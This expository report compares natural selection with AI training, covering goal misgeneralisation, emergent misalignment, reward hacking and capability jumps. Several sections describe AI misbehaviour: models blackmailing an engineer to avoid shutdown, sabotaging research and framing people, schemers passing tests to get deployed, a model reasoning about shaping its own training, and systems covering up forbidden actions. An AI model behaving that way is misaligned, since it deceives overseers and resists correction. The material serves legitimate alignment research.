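A simple model shows how choosing the best layers can do this. Suppose a peaceful hen lays 200 eggs a year. A bully lays 20 more by taking more food, but she causes each of her eight cage-mates to lay 15 fewer.

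| Bullies in a cage of nine | Eggs per bully | Eggs per peaceful hen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 200 | 200 |
| 1 | 220 | 185 | 189 |
| 4 | 175 | 140 | 156 |
| 9 | 100 | – | 100 |

In every mixed cage, the bullies lay 35 more eggs than the other hens, so a breeder who selects the best individual layers ends up with bullies, and average production halves. Selecting the best cages instead produces peaceful hens. This works better when sisters are housed together, because bullies then tend to share a cage and the cages differ more.

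The commercial strain had different ancestors from Muir's hens, so its high mortality may not be entirely due to how breeders selected it. *Incorporation of Competitive Effects in Forest Tree or Animal Breeding Programs* (Muir, 2005) describes a later, better-matched comparison, in which Muir bred two lines of quail from the same stock and selected both for body weight. The line selected on each bird's own weight made no clear gain, while the line selected with allowance for each bird's effect on its cage-mates grew heavier.

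### What a developer gains by choosing

Muir saw hens kill one another and changed the measure he used to select them. Natural selection cannot make that kind of correction. The human mismatch may have arisen partly because nobody foresaw new conditions or corrected the result. This feature doesn't carry over to AI training, where developers can test a model, find a bad tendency and change the data or the reward.

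Breeders don't need a perfect measure to make progress. Suppose a test score has a correlation of 0.7 with real friendliness. Breeding from the top 5% of scorers gives parents who are about 2.1 standard deviations above average on the test and 1.4 above average in friendliness. How much of that reaches the offspring depends on inheritance, but selection still pushes toward friendliness. This central part of Christiano's argument is sound, and the results from breeding foxes support it.

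The same selection also strengthens anything else that raises the score, and developers can correct only the failures that someone notices. If a model misbehaves in one situation in 10,000, a developer who tries 1,000 random situations has a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Some situations are also hard to stage. Defenders of the original analogy stress that a bred dog never gains the power to do without people, whereas a very capable AI might, and no test can convincingly offer a model control of the world. Christiano doubts that training will ever involve such a drastic distribution shift, because developers can keep training the model as its ability gradually rises. His argument depends on ability not jumping suddenly.

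People may also notice a problem and leave it alone. Pugs struggle to breathe because breeders selected for flat faces. Breeders can hear the dogs struggling, but they keep breeding for flat faces because buyers like them.

AI developers face similar temptations, and they too select on stand-ins. They want a helpful and honest assistant, but they can only score whether a user liked the answer or a program passed its tests. The LessWrong post gives the example of a model that agrees with a distressed user's delusions, and attributes this to the aim of making the model enjoyable to use. Like one hen's egg count, a rating at the end of a conversation measures the immediate benefit and misses harm that comes later or falls on someone else. Developers could instead score how users are doing a month later, as Muir scored whole cages, but they would get far fewer scores and wait much longer for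 each.

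## What trained models show about inner goals

If the inner-goals argument is right, networks trained by gradient descent should sometimes learn proxies and keep pursuing them competently when the proxies no longer serve the developers' objective. Researchers can test this without reference to biology. Small game-playing networks do behave this way. The evidence from language models is more mixed, and the human writing they learned from is a simpler explanation for much of their misbehaviour.

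### Agents that learned the wrong goal

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstration of goal misgeneralisation, which they define as an agent keeping its skills in new conditions but using them to pursue the wrong goal. They trained agents with a policy-gradient method on video games with computer-generated levels, then changed one feature of the levels.

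| Game | Training levels | Test levels | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | The coin is always at the right-hand end | The coin is in a random place | Ran to the end, usually ignoring the coin |
| Maze with cheese | The cheese is always in the top right corner | The cheese is in a random place | Went to the top right corner |
| Maze with a line | The goal is a yellow line | There is a yellow gem and a red line | Chose the yellow gem 89% of the time |
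| Keys and chests | Chests outnumber keys two to one, and only opening chests earns reward | Keys outnumber chests two to one | Collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests |

The maze with a line is close to a real version of the red-door maze. Colour and shape both identified the goal in training, and the agent mostly followed colour when the two were separated. The keys resemble sugar in human evolution. They were scarce and valuable in training, and the agent kept hoarding them when they were plentiful.

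An agent running to the end of a CoinRun level often hits the coin by accident, so the success rates need careful interpretation. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.1% of test levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. The trained agent could have done slightly better just because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Varying the training levels largely fixed the problem. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels, the agent went for the coin far more reliably in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that placing coins anywhere in the last fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere in a new level. The agent in the maze with cheese needed more variation, and kept using location as a guide until the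 cheese had appeared across quite a large region.

The analogy with evolution predicts this result, and Langosco and colleagues mention people's interest in food and love as a precedent. But one could also predict it without biology, because two goals can earn the same reward. In their account, the network will tend to learn whichever goal uses simpler features or gives more frequent feedback. The experiments support proponents' claim that gradient descent can produce a network that competently pursues a proxy, and critics' claim that a developer who knows about the proxy can easily remove it.

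It is unclear how well the word "goal" describes what these agents learned. Langosco and colleagues count an agent as having a goal if pursuit of some reward explains its behaviour better than a fixed, unoptimised routine does. By that test, the CoinRun agent had the goal of moving right. Yet the part of the network that estimated future reward had learned to assign high value to a location, so no single objective governed the whole network. These agents also learned only from their games and had read nothing about coins or what their developers wanted.

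### Narrow training with broad effects

Training can change a language model in ways that have little to do with the behaviour being trained. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw but didn't mention it. The model learned to write insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also began to recommend crimes, praise Nazi ideology and assert that AIs should enslave humans. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none before fine-tuning. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

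The rate was about 50% for the more capable GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. GPT-4o's rate was only 6% on a broader set of 48 questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that two models with the same overall rate can misbehave in quite different ways, so it scores eight kinds of misconduct separately.

The most informative control used the same insecure code but had the user explicitly ask for flawed code, for example to teach a class. Training on these examples did not produce similar misbehaviour, and neither did training on secure code. The misbehaviour therefore seemed to depend on what the examples implied about the writer's intentions.

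There are two main explanations. One is that a model that learned to predict human writing treats the bad code as evidence about its author. Someone who secretly sabotages a stranger's program is probably malicious in other ways, so the model starts to write as that sort of person. The other is that the parameter changes that produce bad code also happen to alter unrelated answers, much as selection on one trait produces correlated responses in others.

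*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested these explanations on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Nadaf had the model read identical answers twice, once attributed to a reckless speaker and once to a careful one, and recorded how its internal signals differed. The differences lay in similar directions for four unrelated subjects, so the model already had something like a general representation of recklessness. When Nadaf blocked those directions throughout fine-tuning on bad examples, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Blocking random directions changed nothing. Adding the reckless directions to a model that had not been fine-tuned on bad examples produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

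Another of Nadaf's results fits the first explanation. Spreading a fixed number of bad examples over four subjects made the model more misaligned, as we would expect if consistently bad advice across subjects is stronger evidence about its author.

Other results from the same model are harder to reconcile with this account. Blocking the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so it may have prevented the model from learning anything from those examples. A first training step on harmless chat pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly more directly than a first step on insecure code did. The well-known control also failed, with 4.5% to 8.0% of answers misaligned after training on the educational version, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% after training on insecure code.

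Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the shifts narrow training causes in a model's internal signals on training questions overlap in direction with those on unrelated test questions. Shared parameters would produce this overlap, as would a change in the model's character, and both explanations could be true. Learning to imitate many authors could give a model shared directions for kinds of author, and gradient descent would then move the model along them.

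The example of human evolution did not predict emergent misalignment. A taste for sugar is a specific drive that once helped humans survive and reproduce, whereas nothing in the coding data rewarded praise for dictators. Betley and colleagues distinguish the effect from goal misgeneralisation and describe it as "non-goal-directed". The finding counts against the hope that precise credit assignment would confine the effects of training to the behaviour in the data. It also fits poorly with the expectation of unpredictable alien preferences, because the character that emerged was a familiar kind of human villain.

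### Cheating that spreads

Reward hacking, or earning a high score by cheating, can arise in ordinary training, whereas deliberately training a model on bad code is artificial. Anthropic researchers reported in November 2025 that a model that learned to cheat in training also began to misbehave in other ways. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) describes a model from Anthropic's research that was motivated to reward hack when writing code but behaved well in chat, so a developer who tested only its chat behaviour would have missed the problem.

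Either natural selection or gradient descent should produce cheating when cheating scores well. Evolution strategies also exploited a flawed reward in one of the earlier experiments. The spread from cheating to other misconduct looks more like emergent misalignment, in which a model learns what kind of character cheats.

If so, developers should be able to limit the spread by changing what the cheating implies. One method, inoculation prompting, changes the training instructions to match what the reward favours. A model told to exploit a test is following instructions when it does so, which makes training less likely to weaken its habit of following them. The control with openly requested insecure code works similarly. Natural selection has no counterpart, since the effect of a mutation doesn't depend on how anyone describes the task.

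### Training on cases and training on reasons

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied the opposite problem of how to get good behaviour to spread. Earlier Claude models had sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of examples and measured its average rate of misconduct in three such dilemmas, which tempted it to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

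| Training examples | Amount of text (tokens) | Misconduct in the dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well and reasons about its values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

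A token is a word or word fragment. In the last row the AI never faces a temptation itself, so the examples differ much more from the test. They still worked as well as 28 times as much text about dilemmas like those in the test, and the model trained on them also did best on a broader audit of its behaviour. The quality of the examples mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why, and without that step misconduct was 19%.

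Training on cases similar to the test carried over poorly to other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained on such cases, almost never committed blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained with the newer methods. After training on similar cases, a low score on the test dilemmas was a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere.

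Kutasov and colleagues think the original misconduct came mainly from text prediction. Safety training had consisted mostly of chat, so when the model acted alone with tools, it continued the scene as a story about an AI, and in many such stories the AI is dangerous. Two results fit this account. The model misbehaved more when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. In one experiment, training on a large set of documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The improvements survived later reinforcement learning.

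OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports much less success with a similar idea. OpenAI trained a model on documents about either aligned or misaligned AIs. The misaligned documents worsened behaviour in situations close to those they described, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason at length. In more realistic tests, the two sets of documents produced similar scores. The two companies used different models and documents, so their results don't contradict each other, but they show that training on documents about good conduct is not a reliable remedy.

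Lindsey (2026), who works at Anthropic, is similarly cautious in *Interpretability team priorities update*, judging that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions real incidents in which Claude and other systems attacked people's computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

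Proponents of the inner-goals argument can fairly cite the poor results of training on cases, since they had warned that good behaviour in training reveals little about behaviour elsewhere. But imitation explains the failure more simply, because a model that hasn't learned how to act in some situation falls back on patterns in its pretraining text. The success of training on reasons favours the critics, because developers can explain what they want in words a language model already understands, while natural selection had no way to explain anything to a genome.

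### Selection without the biology

Mallen and Shlegeris apply the idea of selection inside a single network. Their behavioural selection model concerns "cognitive patterns", meaning any computations in the AI that influence its actions. Reinforcement learning strengthens the patterns that led to rewarded behaviour. The model predicts that the most influential patterns in the finished system will tend to be those whose behaviour during training caused them to be strengthened.

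Suppose a coding agent earns one point for each of ten tests its program passes, plus up to two points from an automated grader that judges how good the work looks. One of the tests is wrong and rejects correct programs. Different motivations might then score as follows:

| What the AI seeks | Tests passed | Grader's score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct program its developers want | 9 | 1 | 10 |
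| Passing the tests | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Reward | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Passing the tests and pleasing the grader | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Long-term power, which requires being deployed | 10 | 2 | 12 |

The intended motivation comes last because the scoring is flawed. The bottom three tie, and Mallen and Shlegeris treat them as examples of three broad possibilities. A fitness-seeker wants reward, or something else that directly leads training to strengthen it. A "kludge" is a collection of narrower drives that together score well. A schemer wants something in the distant future and behaves well in training to gain the influence to bring it about.

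These motivations score equally, so reward does not favour one over another, just as it did not favour doors over redness. The outcome then depends on what Mallen and Shlegeris call implicit priors, which include habits from text prediction and a tendency towards simple or quickly computed motivations. A strong prior can also keep a lower-scoring motivation dominant. If the intended motivation starts with 90 times the influence of reward-seeking, reward-seeking overtakes it only after selection has favoured reward-seeking by a factor of more than 90. Training often stops well before that, and a model may never try some of the tricks that would have earned more reward.

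Unlike early humans, who had no concept of genetic fitness, a language model can have a concept of reward, so it might come to want reward itself. Someone who reasoned only from human evolution would expect the model to want proxies for reward and might overlook this possibility.

Developers also select among models by testing them before release. Mallen and Shlegeris describe an "honest test," in which developers credibly offer a model high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker accepts, which exposes it to the developers, but a schemer may refuse so that it gets deployed. These tests can therefore remove reward-seekers and leave schemers in place.

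One acknowledged gap in the behavioral selection model is that it works badly if early accidents in training determine everything that follows. For example, a few penalties might teach an AI never to try a trick that would later have been rewarded. Mallen (2026) adds in *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* that it also leaves out anything resembling culture, as well as reflection, which might turn out to be the main source of an AI's motivations. Much of human motivation comes from culture, and AIs that share memories could change each other's aims after training ends.

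It is also better for listing possibilities than for ranking them. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), a collaboration with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tries to supply measurements. It introduces a formal method for calculating which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common, and tests the method on real training runs. The Price equation addresses a similar question about populations, but the researchers can answer this one by observing the networks themselves.

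### Goals that shape their own training

A schemer needs to take account of how training will change it. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) found reasoning of this kind in GLM-5.3, a language model from China, during routine tests that did not mention training. The model occasionally considered that its actions might be reinforced and so shape later models, and it factored this into its decisions. It seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted, but the same reasoning could protect bad goals. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that this reasoning grew out of reward-seeking during reinforcement learning.

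Some writers compare this possibility with genes that get into more than half of an animal's sperm or eggs, for example by disabling the sperm that lack them. Suppose a rare variant reaches 90% of a carrier's offspring instead of the usual 50%, but carriers have 20% fewer offspring. An ordinary variant that reduced offspring by that much would leave 0.8 copies for each copy in the previous generation. This one leaves 0.8 × 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.44 copies, so it spreads even though it harms the animals that carry it.

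The parallel holds in one respect. In reinforcement learning, a model's choices produce its training data, so a goal that influences those choices can influence the next update. For example, a model might avoid a behaviour that would be rewarded but would weaken its present goal. This could delay the change to its goal for a long time, because ordinary policy gradient strengthens rarely tried behaviours very slowly.

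The mechanisms are otherwise quite different. A cheating gene spreads automatically, without foresight, by displacing the rival copy in the same animal. A network has only one value for each parameter, so there is no rival copy to displace. A goal can protect itself only through the model's behavior, which requires the model to have information about training, predict correctly what training will reward, and act consistently on that prediction. Part of a network might also persist because changing it would raise the loss, but in that case it persists because it is useful, which is how training is supposed to work.

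The defences also differ. Sexual reproduction keeps shuffling genes, which makes it hard for a group of them to spread together at the expense of the rest, and other genes can evolve to suppress one that spreads at their expense. Gradient descent has no equivalent of either. But developers can train a model on answers they have written or chosen, which has no parallel in a breeding population. The model's own choices then don't affect the data, so not trying a behaviour doesn't prevent the model from learning it.

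Evolution gives a reason to look for processes that distort their own selection, but the danger in AI comes from knowledge and planning, which cheating genes lack. Observations of GLM-5.3 are better evidence of that danger than any gene is. They also make good behaviour in tests somewhat less reassuring, because a model may act differently when it believes its answers will be used to train it.

### Whether the comparison is still needed

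Some critics conclude that the comparison with evolution is no longer useful. Before anyone could train a capable network, a distant analogy may have been the best evidence available. Researchers can now train one, change 2% of its training data and test which goals it pursues. They have also found that a model's behaviour depends on human stories, the reasons given in its training examples and the apparent intentions behind a request. Natural selection has no counterpart to these, so someone reasoning from evolution would have been slow to think of them.

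The usual reply is that today's models may not be representative of much more capable ones. Evan Hubinger, first author of the paper that introduced much of the vocabulary of inner goals, takes this position in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He describes most current language models as "pretty well aligned" but is very worried about future ones. Kutasov and colleagues likewise say they lack systematic evidence on how their methods work at larger scales.

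Some recent findings strengthen this reply. Emergent misalignment was much more common in GPT-4.1 than in weaker models. Lindsey reports that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it harder to learn why they acted as they did. Mallen and Shlegeris doubt that even their own model will apply once AIs do most of the work of building other AIs.

Carlsmith is more reassured by current models. He argues that if a mix of strange drives makes them behave fairly well, a similar mix might do the same in more powerful systems. He limits this argument to models that are not faking good behaviour, and accepts that developers may have to get the first dangerous case right without having seen one like it.

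The reply is right that there is a gap in the evidence, but that gap does not make evolution relevant. Evolution is no longer needed as evidence that gradient descent can produce proxies, because the game-playing agents directly demonstrate it. Evolution is also a poor guide to which proxies a language model will learn, compared with the model's training text and rewards.

Evolution still offers evidence that no experiment on current models does, because humans' options grew enormously while their basic drives stayed much the same. People who gained supermarkets and contraception kept wanting sweet food and sex. This gives some reason to expect an AI's learned goals, good or bad, to persist as its power grows. But it is only one case, and it bears on AI only if AI systems also gain abilities much faster than their developers can retrain them.

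## Whether the human capability jump predicts one in AI

Humans went from stone tools to moon landings while their genes barely changed. Proponents of the capability-jump argument expect a similar jump once a trained system can gain abilities by itself. Pope replies that the human jump had a specific cause that AI training lacks, and that evolution is therefore no guide to how suddenly AI will improve.

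### Learning that disappears at death

Natural selection changes a species once per generation, while every animal in that generation learns throughout its life. Almost everything an animal learns disappears when it dies. Pope assumes a deliberately low rate of two small changes to a brain each second, which adds up to about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while selection changes the genes once.

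Human culture began to preserve some of this learning. If one part in 10,000 of what a generation learns is passed on through culture, that still amounts to about 120,000 brain updates per generation, so Pope concludes that culture advances roughly 100,000 times as fast as genes. This estimate treats one brain update as equal to one generation of selection, which is little more than a guess. But even if a brain update carries only one bit and a generation of selection carries 600, the generous limit from Hledík and colleagues, culture would still advance 200 times as fast.

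Gradient descent works directly on the network that does the learning, and each step starts from the result of the last. According to Pope, a developer who wanted to reproduce the human jump would need to build an inner learner whose own objective leaves out human values, give it about a billion times as much optimization as the outer process, and never intervene. Researchers have tried much milder versions. One well-known method used 10 to 40 times as much computation on the inner learner as on the outer loop, and later work got about the same performance after removing nearly all of the inner part.

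Companies do usually discard the old model's parameters and train the new one from random parameters. Pope answers that each leading model uses several times as much computation as the one before. If the factor is ten, all the earlier models together used only 11% as much computation as the newest, so even perfect reuse of their training would save little computation.

### Retention in the Price equation

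The transmission term of the Price equation includes whatever happens between one generation and the next, so it can describe this argument. Let z be how much an individual knows at the end of life. Each child starts with a fraction r of what its parent knew and then learns a further amount g. The change from parent to child is

Δz = g − (1 − r)z

The g is itself the sum of a huge number of learning steps. Each step strengthens behaviours that worked, so it has a Price equation of its own, with the behaviours in one brain in place of the individuals in a population. Nesting that learning inside the equation for generations gives

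Δz̄ = r Cov(w, z) + g − (1 − r)z̄

If r is zero, the selection term is also zero. Knowledgeable parents may raise more children, but those children start with none of their parents' knowledge, so every generation finishes at g.

Suppose knowledge doesn't affect how many children people have, so the covariance is zero. The stock of knowledge then stops changing when it reaches g/(1 − r).

| Share passed on (r) | Stock settles at | Generations to close 90% of the gap |
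|---|---|---|
| 0 | g | – |
| 0.5 | 2g | 4 |
| 0.9 | 10g | 22 |
| 0.99 | 100g | 230 |

People in the bottom row know 100 times as much as people in the top row entirely because of higher retention, since their brains learn no faster. At 20 years per generation, most of the rise takes about 4,600 years, which is very quick compared with genetic change. Raising r by 0.01 adds about 1% to the stock when r starts at 0, but doubles it when r starts at 0.98.

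Pope's one part in 10,000 is the share of new learning that enters the culture at all, while r is the share of the existing stock that survives each handover. A large stock can still build up from a small share of new learning if r is close to 1.

In the simple model, knowledge always levels off, but human knowledge so far hasn't. One likely reason is that knowledge helps people learn more. Suppose each person learns g plus an extra 10% of whatever they inherited. With r at 0.90, the stock still levels off, at 100g. With r at 0.92, it keeps growing, eventually by about 1.2% per generation. The threshold is at about 0.91, so a small and gradual improvement in retention can separate a species that stagnates from one that keeps advancing. Growth just past the threshold is slow, though, so crossing it need not produce a sudden event.

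### How well anyone understands the human case

Some critics think Pope's history is speculative, because other animals also pass on what they learn. Young chimpanzees pick up tool use by watching their mothers, many songbirds learn their songs from adults, and beavers leave their dams to later generations. Keeping useful knowledge is such an obvious advantage that ways of doing so should have evolved repeatedly, and they did. It is therefore unclear why a huge gain would still have been available, and only to humans.

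The retention model partly resolves this. An animal tradition with an r of 0.5 only doubles what each generation knows, so animal culture can be widespread even if only a species with r near the top of its range could make a large gain. It is wrong to say that animals keep nothing, but Pope's argument would work almost as well with the weaker claim that they keep too little for knowledge to accumulate.

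The critics' second point, which the model can't rule out, is that human ancestors could perhaps already pass on plenty of knowledge, and what changed was the content. Fire reduced the energy needed for digestion, language made instructions precise, and trade let people specialise. On this view, culture became an evolutionary process of its own, in which ideas that spread well replaced ideas that didn't, and it produced one large advantage after another. In an extreme hypothetical version, reciting one particular 128-bit string gives whoever knows it a large advantage. Transmission could have been good enough for a million years before anybody discovered the string, and the discovery would then cause the jump.

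If the cause was poor retention, developers can check whether an AI system has the same defect, but if it was a lucky discovery, nobody can say whether AI systems are about to make a comparable one.

Pope holds that once we know what mechanism caused the human jump and that AI development lacks it, we should stop citing evolution on this subject altogether. Critics reply that if civilisation had developed steadily over millions of years, people would surely have counted that as a reason to expect gradual progress in AI, so the actual jump must be at least slight evidence against gradual progress.

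The critics are right that the human jump should raise our credence in an AI jump, but how much depends on what caused the human one. Suppose someone starts with a 20% credence in an AI jump. If the human record is twice as likely in a world where AI also jumps as in one where it doesn't, that credence should rise to 33%. If it is only 1.1 times as likely, because the human jump mostly had causes peculiar to humans, the credence should rise to 22%. Pope's argument supports something like the smaller update rather than none, because we aren't certain how the human jump happened.

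### What current AI systems keep

Pope's claim that AI has no loss of learning to repair is true of training but much less true of a model in use. A language model's parameters stay fixed during use, so it keeps nothing it works out in a conversation once the conversation ends. For that kind of learning, r is zero, as it is for a wolf that discovers a better way to hunt.

Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor guide to how AI training behaves, but thinks Pope leaves out most of what makes science advance. Progress requires people to generate ideas and pass them on, select the ones that hold up, and keep building on those. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with paper and pens will come out knowing more mathematics, even without new data. Byrnes summarises Pope as arguing that language models, like humans, pass on ideas far more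 readily than animals do. He replies that in January 2025 the public models could not yet select ideas in a way that let progress accumulate, with a partial exception for mathematics, where a proof checker can do the selecting.

Selection matters because retention also preserves mistakes. If an AI saves every conclusion it reaches and later reasons from all of them, a higher r could make the AI worse.

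Byrnes uses "sharp left turn" to mean the arrival of AI that learns in this open-ended way in any field. He distinguishes this from AIs doing AI research, which he compares to early humans breeding cleverer children. Humans never did that, and have roughly the same brains as 100,000 years ago. They gained nearly everything since then by learning. He doesn't expect the change in AI to happen overnight, and would bet on it taking longer than a single training run.

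Several existing practices already keep some of what AI systems work out:

| Practice | What carries over | Do developers train a model before it uses the gain? |
|---|---|---|
| Learning within one conversation | Nothing, once it ends | No |
| Notes that a model saves for later sessions | Text | No |
| Agents that share results with one another | Text and code | No |
| Training new models on earlier models' output | Changed parameters | Yes |
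| AI systems that help with AI research | Methods, code and data | Yes |

The notes and shared results are the closest counterparts to human culture. Their r is above zero, but a later session has to find the right note, fit it into a limited prompt and judge whether it is correct. Unlike people, AI systems can also pass on what they learn by direct copying, without loss. If a developer lets one copy's parameters change as it works, the developer can give every other copy the same parameters at once.

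Long reasoning during reinforcement learning resembles Pope's recipe in another way. If a model writes 10,000 tokens per attempt and makes 1,000 attempts per training step, it produces 10 million tokens of reasoning for every change to its parameters. That is well short of a billion but still substantial. However, two of Pope's other conditions fail. The model starts each attempt with what it has already learned about human aims, and developers can score its reasoning as well as its answer, whereas natural selection could not act directly on thoughts.

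### AI research that AI speeds up

Pope named two ways AI progress could still be fast. AI systems could contribute to AI research, or they could seek out new training data that gives them useful abilities. He expected both to produce a smaller relative jump than human culture did.

AI's contribution to research is now large enough to measure. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated how much Anthropic's models speed up the company's own work. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's central estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the baseline as March 2024 to October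 2025 and reports that METR observed no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report, which makes the finding about bottlenecks hard for outsiders to check.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration": the pace must be twice the fastest sustained before AI contributed much, and AI must plausibly be the cause. The company has said it may be about to meet this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation.

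OpenAI's data show an even clearer break. The company published results for 13 of its models on predicting the same set of text from its own codebase, which it had kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fit two straight lines to the models' loss, a measure of prediction error. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. The steeper line covers less than a year, and the change in slope could have come from larger training runs, better data or help from AI.

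Whatever the cause, this acceleration differs from the one in the capability-jump argument. In that argument, a trained system would gain ability at a pace that training does not set. Here the loss measures how well training is working, and engineers, with growing help from AI, are speeding up this outer process.

Research methods, code and data already pass from one generation of models to the next with little loss, because companies and their staff keep them. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that developers need about six times less training computation each year to reach the same ability. In the retention model, r is already high, so AI researchers mainly raise g, the amount that each round of research adds. Doubling g only doubles the pace of progress, far less than the hundredfold gain from improving retention.

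AI research could still enter a runaway feedback loop, in which better models speed up research and faster research produces better models. Suppose research now moves at twice its old pace, so a year's worth of progress at the old rate takes six months. If each year's worth of progress doubles the pace again, the next five years' worth will take less than 12 months in total. If each adds only 10% to the pace, they will take 25 months. A single measurement of the current speed can't distinguish between these cases, because both start at twice the old pace.

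A jump in AI capability might be held back because some inventions help much only at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a new network design saves 10% on a small training run but makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. If real inventions work this way, some past "algorithmic" progress came from growing computing power, and AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips would make less of it. Davidson thinks the effect is small, because companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, too short a time for scale to change much. Davidson is guessing about their practice, and asks them to publish the figures.

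Lifland and colleagues now all expect that, unless developers deliberately slow down, 2027 will bring an AI that a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers. In August, the one who expected this soonest gave even odds of it happening before 2029. If they are right, AI abilities will grow very fast, for reasons that have little to do with why human abilities grew faster than human genes changed.

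### Whether alignment falls behind

Fast progress is dangerous if developers can't correct a system's goals as quickly as its abilities change. Suppose they need three months to find a bad tendency and train it out. If progress doubles in speed, six months' worth of progress at the old pace will happen in that time. If it becomes ten times faster, two and a half years' worth will, and at Pope's ratio for human culture, 25,000 years' worth. Natural selection could not keep up with culture, but developers plausibly can keep up with AI at today's pace, especially if AI also speeds up their safety work.

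Developers could also delay capability gains until oversight catches up, whereas evolution could not have paused human culture until genes caught up. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, describes a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, in which companies agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and don't pass each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a set milestone. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but warns that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. For example, it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. He also writes that developers must not let AI improve itself without human oversight.

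The capability-jump argument also claims that goals carry over to new conditions less well than skills do. Pope disagrees, citing how AI has developed. He lists eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in capability, such as better optimizers and longer training on good text, and expects almost every pairing of a technique with an advance to work after ordinary engineering fixes. He makes an exception for methods that depend on a network's internal structure. Researchers could test all 88 pairs, as he suggests. But these advances made existing training cheaper or more effective. None let a model keep learning without limit after its developers had finished with it, so compatibility with them is weak evidence about a system that does keep learning this way.

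Pope considers AI-chosen training data the riskier of his two routes, because a model's values depend much more on its data than on its architecture or optimizer. Models trained on text from earlier models could drift in ways that are hard to predict.

Byrnes illustrates his worry by replacing evolution with a fictional designer called Ev. She builds humans 100,000 years ago, gives them innate drives such as a liking for sugar and a dislike of pain, and checks that the drives work well in the Africa of the time. She then leaves, and returns to find ice cream, video games, and people who take drugs to change the appetites she gave them. Much of this would have surprised her, because humans had created options that did not exist when she tested the drives. Ev is more like an AI developer than natural selection is, because she deliberately writes the learning algorithm and the rewards.

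Optimists can answer that people have preferences about things they don't know how to do. For example, someone who couldn't engineer a plague can still be firmly against one. An AI that had learned such preferences would keep applying them as its abilities grew, and could ask when it was unsure. Byrnes accepts that this works if the motivation is robust, but doubts it will survive repeated changes in how the system understands the world. He also concedes that Ev did nothing for 100,000 years, whereas developers can supervise an AI.

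Whether the human capability jump predicts one in AI may depend on where the learning accumulates. When AI speeds up research, each gain requires a new training run, which gives developers a chance to test the model and retrain its goals. When a system learns continuously in use, or agents build up a shared store of knowledge, developers get no such chance before the gains take effect. Continuous learning is therefore the closer parallel to the human jump, and evolution's record should worry developers more in that case. Even then the parallel is limited, because nobody supervised early humans, so we can't learn from their history whether supervision would have worked.

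### When selection acts on AI systems themselves

So far, this report has compared natural selection to training. If AI systems design their successors and the successful ones get copied, selection would act on the systems themselves.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models programs that propose their own successors, with probabilities that depend on how each program works. Humans decide how much computing power each program's descendants get, and that allocation is the program's fitness. The possible designs form an endlessly branching tree, because redesigns are large and the process never returns to an earlier program.

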